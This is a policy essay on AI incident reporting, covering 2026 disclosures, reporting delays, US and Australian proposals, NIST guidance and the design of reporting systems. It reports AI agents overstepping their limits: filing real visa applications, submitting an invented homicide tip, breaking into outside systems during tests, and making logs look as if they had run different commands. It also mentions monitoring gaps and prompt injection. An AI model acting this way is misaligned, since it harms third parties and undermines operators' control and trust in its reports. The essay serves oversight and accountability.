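*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) adds a national security argument. It classes frontier AI development as "security-critical", along with civilian nuclear power, aviation and potentially dangerous life-science research, and proposes a legal duty to report incidents. The comparison is reasonable, but the proposed duty covers models after deployment, while the best-known accidents of 2026 happened during developers' own tests and internal work.

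### The visa forms and the homicide tip

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed two accidents that were minor enough to fall below almost any legal reporting threshold, but both involved public authorities that would clearly have wanted to know about them.

Anthropic tests its models on simulated and real websites, often by asking them to fill in forms. In one test, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that when the copy failed to load, the model found and submitted the real form on a live State Department website. The department received 20 incomplete temporary visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August. It processed none of them and said its systems had not been breached.

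Anthropic told the department on 8 October and published a report the next day. Sources disagree on the year of the August applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) puts them in 2025, but MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), citing the New York Times, places all 20 between May and August 2026. The 2026 date fits most other accounts.

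The other accident happened at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip that it had made up entirely. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the tip, which was worded as a memory of someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page and included a request for the police to get in touch.

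The website's filter marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, shut down the automated test and added another check for future tests, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic said that this and the other incidents in its report had "minimal real-world impact", and that the model seemed to have been producing example content without trying to mislead anyone.

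The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. This matters for any reporting duty that depends on an agent breaking its operator's rules, because an operator that sets fewer rules has fewer incidents to report. Three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and CISA, published voluntary guidance on such incidents in October. As Hoefer explains, the guidance counts an event as a control incident only if the agent breaches limits that its operator set. The visa forms appear to qualify because the model left its practice environment. The homicide tip could have wasted detectives' time and misled a grieving family, but it may not qualify unless a false tip counts as destructive.

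### How long the notices took

The table gives the main dates for six disclosures. All the events happened in 2026. Where the notice was a public announcement, the developer may have contacted the victim privately before that date.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Notice | Delay before and after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI) | From 9 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July | 11 days, then none |
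| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | Up to 54 days, then at least 29 |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | July | Public, 30 July | Up to about 3 months, then under a month |
| Fourth organisation (Anthropic) | January | August | Public, September | About 7 months, then under 2 months |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | By 8 October | State Department, 8 October | Between 5 weeks and 5 months in total |
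| Homicide tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | Philadelphia police, 7 October | 72 days, then 9 |

Most of the known delay came before the developer realised what had happened. The Philadelphia police received notice after 81 days, but nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip for the first 72. A deadline that starts at discovery would have shortened only the last nine days. With a 72-hour limit, the police would have heard by 1 October instead of 7 October.

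The Medicare case supports a deadline more strongly. The same limit would have required OpenAI to contact the agency by 15 August, 26 days before it did. OpenAI waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, and a duty to send an early, incomplete report would have removed that reason.

These dates probably make voluntary disclosure look better than it is, because the table can't include incidents that companies concealed or accidents at companies that never searched their records. Anthropic has four entries partly because it looked so hard for incidents.

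### What voluntary disclosure achieved

One disclosure led to others. Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described its own break-ins and encouraged other laboratories to search their records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the accidents to a misunderstanding with a company that helped run the tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was online. Any developer that used outside testers could check for the same mistake. OpenAI's review of its past agent activity uncovered the Medicare intrusion, and AISI reported its own incident on 4 August, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes.

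The companies also gave outsiders more than most reporting laws would require. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR eight weeks, with an optional extension, to investigate its four break-ins. METR could read transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it. After the visa-form incident, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, according to HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026).

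This is a better record than we would expect if the profit motive kept companies silent. Reputation probably explains some of it, since a developer that conceals an accident risks a worse scandal later. But the disclosures began only after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and OpenAI had reason to think Hugging Face might identify it anyway. Neither pressure exists when the victim notices nothing, as happened with the Medicare portal, and companies may become less open once public attention fades.

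Voluntary sharing within the industry is harder to judge. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement between developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, to exchange information about weaknesses, unauthorised access to models and dangerous capabilities. The agreement covers CBRN and advanced cyber threats but leaves out the victims, and the Institute found few details of how the companies use it.

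### Evidence from other fields

Aviation is the most encouraging example. In 2001 Denmark required pilots and air traffic controllers to report safety incidents, and promised them confidentiality and, in most cases, freedom from punishment. Air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the law and more than 900 in its first year. Because Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, the figures don't separate their effects. The protection probably mattered a great deal, since controllers who admitted a mistake had previously risked a fine and bad publicity.

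In the United States, airlines must report accidents, but pilots report most lesser events voluntarily to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. This offer attracts pilots because they could otherwise face a penalty. Most AI developers face no comparable penalty, which weakens the argument, sometimes made from this example, that reporting need not be compulsory.

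Compulsory reporting can miss events because people don't recognise them as reportable, as has happened in medicine. In 2012 the US health department's inspector general examined a sample of events in which hospital patients were harmed. About 12% of the events met the reporting requirements of the state where they happened, but hospitals had reported only 1%. The inspector general found that this was mostly because hospitals failed to identify the events, not because they deliberately concealed them. AI developers could have the same problem, with far more records to check.

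Data breach laws have clearly increased reporting. When the EU's privacy rules made it compulsory to report many breaches in 2018, reports to the British regulator rose from 3,311 in one financial year to 13,840 in the next. The benefits to the public appear smaller. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared American states before and after they passed breach laws and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6%. That may understate the laws' value, since a company might also improve its security to avoid having to notify people of breaches.

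Companies seem to withhold the worst news when they can. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) studied cyberattacks on American public companies before the current securities rule. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders discovered an attack the company had withheld, compared with 0.7% for attacks companies had disclosed. Part of that gap may reflect investors punishing the concealment rather than the severity of the attack. Legal protection alone has not solved the problem. In 2015 Congress shielded companies that share technical signs of cyberattacks with the government, but the number of signs shared through the main federal programme fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one important participant stopped contributing.

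Compulsion seems to raise the number of reports, provided the people responsible can recognise a reportable event. There is much less evidence that it lowers candour. The Danish figures suggest that punishment harms candour more than the duty to report does.

### Objections and replies

#### Legal exposure

A useful report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out this information could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. Companies have reason to fear this. A non-profit law group sued OpenAI after the company disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, and the White House task force described Anthropic's reported incidents as unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems. A lawyer who read that description would advise the next company to put as little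 as possible in its report.

Lawmakers can reduce this risk by restricting how courts and regulators use the reports. CIRCIA, the American cyber reporting law, already bars the use of reports as evidence in lawsuits, though claimants can still seek the underlying records. Such protection makes it somewhat harder to prove a case, but without a report many victims would never learn that they had a case. A duty to report also prevents a company's lawyers from recommending silence, though they can still recommend a brief report.

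#### Help for attackers

A public report about an unrepaired flaw could help criminals find a target. If OpenAI had announced the Medicare intrusion in August before contacting the agency, the portal would have been in more danger than if the company had said nothing. This is a good argument for telling the victim and the authorities privately first, but it doesn't justify keeping the incident from them.

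Private reports create a different risk, because an agency that collects them becomes an attractive target. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held security assessments chemical plants had been legally required to submit. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data. Criminals can also exploit rules that require public disclosure. In 2023 a ransomware gang complained to the US securities regulator that one of its victims had failed to disclose the attack.

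#### Dangerous biological detail

If a model helped somebody solve a problem with a dangerous pathogen, a report that included the full transcript might give the same help to anyone who obtained it. The developer might need to show the transcript to a specialist to find out which sentences were dangerous.

Most recipients of a report don't need the technical content, however. In an initial report, the developer could say that its model had given substantial help with a biological weapon, describe the user and the urgency, and keep the technical content on its own servers for specialists with security clearance to inspect. The authorities would lose some time. But without a report, they might not know about the user, and the developer would have to judge the danger alone.

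#### Too many trivial reports

A law that required a report for each of the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in Anthropic's search would overwhelm any regulator, even though the search confirmed only a handful of serious cases. The British breach figures also give some support to the objection that regulators would receive too many reports, because the regulator required the organisation to act in fewer than a fifth of the cases it closed.

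The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, wants narrow definitions of reportable incidents and mostly voluntary reporting of near misses and other warning signs. Its members would have to comply with any reporting duty, so they have an interest in keeping it narrow, but others have suggested a similar division. One proposal, described in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, would make reports compulsory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and CBRN threats, and voluntary for near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, also examines how compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels can work together.

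The weakness of this division is that a near miss may be the only warning before a catastrophe. Hoefer argues that near misses can reveal what repeatedly almost fails, and Tsipursky, in *AI near misses*, notes that Australia already collects them in aviation and healthcare. Actual CBRN attacks are extremely rare, so reports limited to actual harm would provide almost nothing to learn from. It seems better to accept some unnecessary reports about these weapons than to use the same reporting threshold for them as for failed website tests.

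#### An incentive not to look

If a reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, the company can avoid it by not looking for incidents. Anthropic's search led to criticism from the Philadelphia police and the White House, while a competitor that did not search had no findings to explain. A duty to report could further discourage companies from searching by attaching fines to what they find.

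This objection is correct about a reporting duty on its own. Lawmakers can meet it by also requiring developers to monitor their agents and keep the records, so that failing to monitor is a violation too. This law would be more expensive and intrusive, but the delays in the table suggest that monitoring would help victims more than shortening a deadline from 15 days to three.

#### The burden on small firms

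A short report costs little to write, but searching for incidents to report can be expensive. OpenAI spent more than $500,000 a day on its review. A small firm would have fewer records to search, but also fewer engineers and probably no lawyer who specialises in incident reporting.

Most of the American proposals would apply only to developers of the most powerful models, who can afford to report incidents. But a small company can now run a capable open-weight model or strip the safeguards from one. With an exemption based only on revenue, companies like the fine-tuning firm and the reseller in the hospital example would have no duty to report. A lighter duty, to report only serious harm they already know about, would cover them at a modest cost.

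#### Decentralised disclosure

Some critics would prefer developers to tell the people affected, warn each other and publish what they had learned, rather than report to a central government collection and wait for an agency to decide what mattered. Software security already works largely like this. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, allows a period such as 90 days for a fix, and then publishes. Researchers don't need a licence to do this, and companies can't keep a flaw secret indefinitely.

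This system works because outsiders can examine the software and threaten to publish what they find. But they can't examine an AI developer's transcripts, so the developer alone decides whether there is anything to disclose. Decentralised disclosure is still the best way to warn a victim quickly, and a legal duty to report could include it. For example, OpenAI's email to Services Australia went straight to the agency that could fix the portal.

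### Moves to compel reporting

#### The White House

On 9 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its report, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI developers that they must immediately disclose incidents, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent it from happening again. President Trump had set up this task force five days earlier under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In a statement quoted by PJ Media, the task force said the process was "not optional". But Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

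That omission matters. A company that cares only about money will report an incident when the net cost of disclosure, $c$, is less than the chance that the incident comes out anyway, $q$, multiplied by the penalty for having concealed it, $F$:

$$c < q \times F$$

In the earlier invented example, disclosure cost the developer a net $4.5 million. If a concealed incident has a 10% chance of coming out, the penalty must exceed $45 million to deter concealment. California's maximum of $1 million per violation falls well short, and the task force's statement adds no certain penalty. Embarrassment can also be a penalty, and large AI companies want the government's goodwill and contracts, so many will probably comply with the task force's demand. Companies that need neither have the least reason to comply.

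The administration would need a new law to impose fines, or an existing power that it could stretch to cover AI incidents. President Biden used emergency powers over industry to require developers to report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office.

The task force then began to build a reporting system. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is designing the process by which companies would warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). No new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting. Two days later, according to MeriTalk, Clayton gave the visa forms as an example of why the task force was considering compulsory reporting. In early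 December, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) still described the task force's recommendations as forthcoming.

#### Congress

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in June, before the summer's accidents came to light. It would require developers of the most capable models to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering it. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

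Under the bill described in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, reportable events include a model's attempts to evade human oversight, theft of its weights, its ability to help attack critical infrastructure, and CBRN risks. Developers would have to report a stolen model before anyone got hurt, which California's law does not require. The bill would protect sensitive information and let companies file an incomplete report at first. But the reports would go to the Commerce Department, and Moran's announcement does not mention notifying victims or penalties for failing to report.

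Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed stronger enforcement in July. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day, so the penalties for hiding an incident could exceed the $45 million in the calculation after 23 days. However, the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It could miss most of the incidents in the table, including the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed two days before the bill appeared.

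A broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, would combine federal incident reporting with limits on state law. Its June draft, described in Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, would have overridden state rules on model development for three years. The version introduced in July would stop states from adding new substantive duties on incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since proposed a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in place. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she was also planning to expand incident reporting and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte.

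None of these bills had become law by the start of December, and they lapse when the new Congress begins in January. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump can still veto their bills. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes interest from both parties in rules for advanced models but calls the scope and timing uncertain.

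#### California and Australia

California may act sooner. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a group of experts he had convened under a September executive order. Random Lengths News lists proposals to expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testers could find accidents that a company had missed or preferred to ignore, and so would not report. These are recommendations to change the law, so developers' duties under SB 53 remain the same for now. If Congress revived and passed the original FRONTIER Act, it could block the expanded reporting.

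Australia's government has gone beyond recommendations and promised legislation. After accepting the 18 proposals from its review of the Medicare breach, it said in November that it would create a dedicated AI safety regulator. Information Age reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies for failing to "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents, refusing independent checks of their models or breaking other safety obligations. This reporting duty would fit the Medicare case well, but it might not cover a false homicide tip, which compromised no data.

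The government has not defined "rapidly" in hours or days, or said whether the reporting period would start when an agent acts or when its developer finds out. For the Medicare portal, the choice of starting point would have moved the deadline by almost eight weeks. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find people able to test the models and investigate the incidents.

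## What a reporting system must contain to work

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, CISA and NSA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, a 14-page guide to handling accidents with AI agents. The guide uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because a recent executive order told agencies to use that term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Its ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are voluntary, but a claimant in a negligence suit might cite them as evidence of what a careful company does.

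The laboratory version of the attack on the medical-supplies distributor can show how a reporting system would work. Suppose the laboratory asks an agent to place orders on a practice copy of the distributor's website. The practice site fails to load, so the agent breaks into the distributor's real portal and copies its customer files.

### Deciding what to report

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the guide's definitions of control and cybersecurity incidents. In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its data is the target. The attack on the distributor is both, because the laboratory lost control of its agent and the distributor lost its files. If the agent had instead spent the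 laboratory's money without permission, that would have been only a control incident.

The operator's limits can be implicit, so the laboratory can't argue that it never told the agent to leave the distributor alone. The guide also lists unauthorised contact with outsiders as an example. This strengthens the case for counting the false homicide tip, even though Anthropic's written instructions did not forbid filling in forms.

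A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the laboratory's network had blocked the agent at the distributor's portal, the attempt would probably have been a near miss. Hoefer reports that GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommends extending reporting rules to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports.

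"Uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker caused, for example through prompt injection, which means hiding commands in content the agent reads, such as a web page. A security company objects, in an article relayed by Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, that investigators start with an account, its permissions and a list of actions, and rarely know at first why the agent acted. This is a good reason not to make the distinction a condition for reporting. The laboratory should report the break-in immediately and work out later whether somebody had tricked its agent.

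NIST may build the same distinction into its main incident-response guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the institute is considering separate parts for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and for misuse, malfunctions and harmful unintended actions.

### Noticing that something happened

The guide recommends that operators define what each agent may do and watch for actions outside those limits. They can also plant canaries, the bait files that the tracing protocol uses, in places the agent should never reach. Agents take so many actions that software has to do most of the monitoring. In research by the same security company, coding agents made about 1.28 million requests to run commands in four weeks, nearly ten for every request from a person.

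Automated monitoring still misses many incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the incidents at a large provider. These were service failures, such as outages, so the share could be quite different for agents that break out of a test. But monitoring probably misses both kinds of incident for the same reason. Engineers write alerts for problems they expect, and few companies would have written one for invented homicide tips. A customer or colleague can notice that something looks odd without an alert.

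A company therefore needs an address where outsiders can report strange behaviour, and someone to read the messages. Services Australia took about 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal. Companies further down the supply chain also need to pass on what they see. Participants at a NIST workshop in May wanted stronger contract terms on notifying customers of incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such a term could require the reseller in the hospital example to warn the developer, which would otherwise never learn about the attack.

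### The first notice and the evidence

In the invented case, the monitoring software misses the break-in. Two days later, an engineer finds a folder of real invoices in the test results. The laboratory should then stop the agent, call the distributor and notify the authorities within hours, even though it can't yet explain what happened.

Switching off one machine may not stop the agent, since an agent can use several connected services. The laboratory also has to cancel the agent's passwords and access keys. The guide says the laboratory should check that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown controls work before it restarts any similar test.

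The distributor needs the call most urgently. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga complains that the guide neglects organisations like this one. He says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October, and that about half reached an outside party. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the reporting stage asks companies to meet their legal duties, share details voluntarily with NIST and the NSA, and inform the public where appropriate. A company could do all of this without telling the victim directly, and the victim might learn of the attack from the news.

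Victims also need to keep their own logs for longer. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's notice came 84 days after the Medicare breach, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. An organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days would have had less than a week to save them after OpenAI's notice, and would probably have had none left by the time Google confirmed the Gemini breach.

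The guide tells the operator to preserve the model's weights and the test environment as far as investigators need them. It also recommends single-use machines, which limit what an agent can leave behind for later. The two recommendations conflict unless the operator copies each machine before discarding it. Rerunning the test can't replace the copy, because a model may behave differently under the same conditions.

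#### Tamper-resistant logs

The guide calls for logs that an agent cannot alter, with trustworthy timestamps and a record of the actions the system refused. The refusals show what the agent tried to do and which controls worked.

One common way to reveal tampering is to link the entries. A hash function, $H$, turns any text into a short code that works like a fingerprint. If $e_n$ is the text of entry number $n$, its code also depends on the code of the entry before it:

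$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, e_n)$$

If an agent changes an entry in the log, the codes for that entry and every later one no longer match. An agent that controlled the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the laboratory should regularly send the latest code to an outside auditor, who never needs to see the log itself.

This method reveals changes made to an entry after the system wrote it, but it can't detect an entry that was false from the start. METR found some transcripts in which OpenAI's agents made it look as if they had run a different command. Investigators therefore have to compare the agent's log with one that the agent doesn't write, such as the network gateway's record of traffic or the distributor's record of opened files.

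### The full report

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a standard set of contents for incident reports: the type of event, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data about the system, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed a more detailed form with 29 items.

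The table shows a shorter form, filled in for the invented case. The first notice leaves several questions unanswered. A good form should allow this, because a company that has to answer every question will delay its report until it can.

| Item | First notice, Wednesday 14:00 | Full report, three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Suspected control incident | Control incident, with no sign of outside instructions |
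| Time | Monday, 02:10 to 05:00; found Wednesday, 10:30 | Same, plus a blocked attempt the previous Friday |
| System | Unreleased model with a web browser and command line | Exact version, instructions, permissions and disabled safeguards |
| Actions | Entered a business portal and copied files | 312 commands, and nine more that the system refused |
| Affected parties | Distributor, telephoned at 13:15 | Distributor and 4,200 of its customers |
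| Harm | Unknown, possibly personal data | Names and addresses copied; no sign that anyone else received them |
| Response | Agent stopped, keys cancelled, machine copied | Files sealed for investigators; similar tests still paused |
| Cause | Unknown | Practice site failed; network rule too broad; no alert for large downloads |
| Remaining doubts | Whether other tests did the same | 38 of 40 similar tests checked; logs missing for two |
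| Corrections | None yet | Exact list of permitted sites; new alert; tests stop if a site fails |

The Friday attempt was a near miss. If anyone had read the record of it, the laboratory could have prevented Monday's attack.

The entry on causes comes from a root-cause analysis, in which investigators keep asking why until they reach something the company can change. Here the analysis gives three causes, each needing a different correction. The agent entered the portal because the practice site had failed. It could reach the portal because the network rule allowed every site at the supplier's hosting company. Nobody noticed because the monitors checked for malicious software but not for large downloads.

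The investigators should also ask why the agent broke into a working website when another one failed. According to Lebanon24, OpenAI's researchers attributed the agents' attack on Hugging Face to training that had rewarded such behaviour. If the invented agent's training had the same fault, a stricter network rule would protect this distributor, but the agent would be just as likely to break into other systems it could reach.

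### Whether a report may be used against its author

In its full report, the laboratory admits that a network rule was too broad and that an obvious alert was missing. If the distributor's lawyers can use the report in court, the laboratory has a reason to write a vaguer one.

Companies already limit what they put in writing after data breaches, because a court may order them to hand it over to people suing them. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give claimants the report its outside investigators had written about a breach. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) found that lawyers often tell investigators to leave out recommendations, and sometimes to write no final report at all. Without a written record of what went wrong, a company may repeat the mistake.

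#### Full exposure

A public company's filing about a cyberattack has no special protection, so investors, regulators and claimants can all use it. Victims learn that they may have a claim, and outsiders can check later whether the company told the truth. However, the company's lawyers will keep the filing short. Unprotected disclosure therefore works better for basic facts, such as who was affected and when, than for an engineer's explanation of what went wrong.

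#### Aviation's protected reports

Pilots' voluntary reports to NASA get much stronger protection. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator may not use a report to punish the pilot unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the regulator learns of an accidental violation some other way, a pilot who reported it promptly usually avoids the penalty, but the finding that the pilot broke a rule stays on record.

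Aviation's reporting system would be hard to copy for AI companies. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, but few companies train the most advanced models, so a useful description of an incident would often identify the company. The system could work better for individual employees. An engineer who saw the Friday attempt could report it confidentially, and an independent body could combine her report with reports from other laboratories.

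#### Limited use

A limited-use rule lets the authorities know who wrote a report but restricts what they may use it for. CIRCIA keeps reports out of lawsuits and bars government agencies from using them to take enforcement action against the company. Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 has a similar rule for businesses that report paying a ransom. The government can use the information to help with the incident but generally not to pursue the business for a civil violation, though it can still investigate crimes.

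The distributor could still sue and demand the laboratory's original logs, and it would know it had a case because the laboratory had called.

In the earlier calculation, only a penalty above $45 million would deter a developer from concealing an accident. Suppose a limited-use rule removes $3 million of the $4.5 million that disclosure would cost it. With the same 10% chance of getting caught, the necessary penalty falls to $15 million:

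$$\frac{4.5 - 3}{0.10} = 15$$

Limited use seems the best rule for most AI incident reports, combined with a notice to the victim that isn't protected. A company should lose the protection if it lies, conceals part of the incident or misses the deadline without a good reason. The rule also shouldn't cover deliberate crimes.

#### The relief proposed on 12 November

On 12 November 2026 the White House's AI task force urged federal agencies to be more lenient after some cyber incidents, but press accounts disagree about which companies would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official, says the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Agencies would limit liability for 12 months, with a possible extension. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve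 liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* says the relief is for companies whose defences AI overwhelmed.

Geller's account is better supported. He quotes a passage about organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place", which fits a bank that hackers have broken into but not a developer whose own agent has escaped. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report on the administration's statement, also distinguishes the task force's discussion of reporting standards for AI developers from its discussion of how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Bloomberg's source may have conflated the two. A developer could still benefit if it was itself the victim, for example if attackers used AI to steal its weights.

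The laboratory in the invented case would therefore get nothing from this relief, though the distributor might. The distributor's customers could still sue, because leniency from federal agencies doesn't bind private claimants. Giving the relief to every victim would remove a fear that discourages reporting, but it would also weaken a reason to keep defences up to date. Agencies would get more in return if they offered the relief only to victims that reported promptly and had taken sensible precautions.

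The statement also left open whether the relief would replace or extend an existing law, according to Infobae's *El grupo de asesores de IA de Trump busca que bancos y* (2026). That law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, was due to expire in December 2026 after short extensions. The law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) lists its protections for companies that share technical signs of an attack, including protection from lawsuits over the sharing, from competition law and from regulators' use of the information. These protections help a company warn others what an attacker's tools look like, but would do little for a laboratory explaining why its agent broke into a portal.

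### Reports about weapons

If a chatbot has helped a user solve a real problem with a dangerous pathogen, the developer can send a general warning immediately and share the technical content only with specialists who have security clearance. In the United States, the warning could go to the FBI, which has a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction in each field office. The warning should identify the user and describe what kind of weapon they seem to want and how far they have got.

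The specialists would read the conversation on an isolated computer and judge whether the advice was correct and whether the user could easily have found it elsewhere. They would send only their conclusions to other agencies, so there would be fewer copies of the conversation for hackers to steal.

Secrecy rules are clearest for nuclear weapons. In the United States, information about their design is legally secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person produced it. Biology has no equivalent category, since most of the relevant knowledge comes from open research that doctors and vaccine developers use. Governments and AI developers would need to agree in advance who may read the transcripts and how long the AI developer keeps them.

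Specialists can sometimes warn developers about a threat without revealing secrets. In 2025 the US National Nuclear Security Administration gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology might be dangerous, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier. Specialists who had read a biological transcript could similarly tell other developers which kind of request to watch for. They would have to word the warning carefully, because a very precise one might reveal which technique had worked.

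### Warning others

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes a formal report to an authority from the ongoing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The laboratory's report is a formal report. Other laboratories need only a short warning that agents may go to a real website when a practice copy fails, but they need it within days, long before the full report is ready.

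If the agent found a flaw in software that other businesses also use, the software's maker also needs to know. Since this summer, the US government has run a clearing house called Gold Eagle, which checks reports of flaws found with AI and helps get them fixed. Wiley notes that Gold Eagle does not replace incident reporting, so the laboratory would have to report the flaw to Gold Eagle and the incident to the incident reporting system.

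Stolen access keys call for a different warning, one that must reach the account owner to be of any use. Lebanon24 reports that OpenCode, a coding service, told some users in October that their keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models had been exposed. Some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in a single night. OpenCode could not cancel the keys itself, so each account owner had to do it with the company that issued the key.

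#### Across borders

A report to an American agency does not automatically help a victim in another country. National cyber response teams already exchange warnings, often with coloured labels that show how widely each warning may be shared. Red limits a warning to its named recipients, and "clear" lets anyone see it. The same labels could work for AI incidents, but they rely on trust.

Legal protection is harder to extend across borders. If the distributor were Australian, an American limited-use rule would not stop an Australian regulator that obtained the laboratory's report from using it. The American agency could pass on only what the distributor needed to protect itself, or the two governments could agree to respect each other's restrictions. The second option would let them exchange full reports, but both countries would need similar rules, and few governments have them yet.

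### Investigation and published lessons

The laboratory's own report may be wrong even if it is honest, and most agencies that receive such reports lack the time or expertise to check them. Serious cases therefore need an independent investigator. Egan and Nie recount the crash of Australia's online census in 2016. Officials and the public suspected foreign spies, but months of investigation showed that poor preparation had left the system open to an amateurish attack.

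The proposed AI Security Review Board would build on the abolished US Cyber Safety Review Board. The old board's best-known inquiry examined how Chinese hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud systems in 2023 and read American officials' email. It found "a cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors", and Microsoft accepted responsibility and said it was adopting all 16 of the board's recommendations. The board did this with part-time members, little money and no power to demand evidence.

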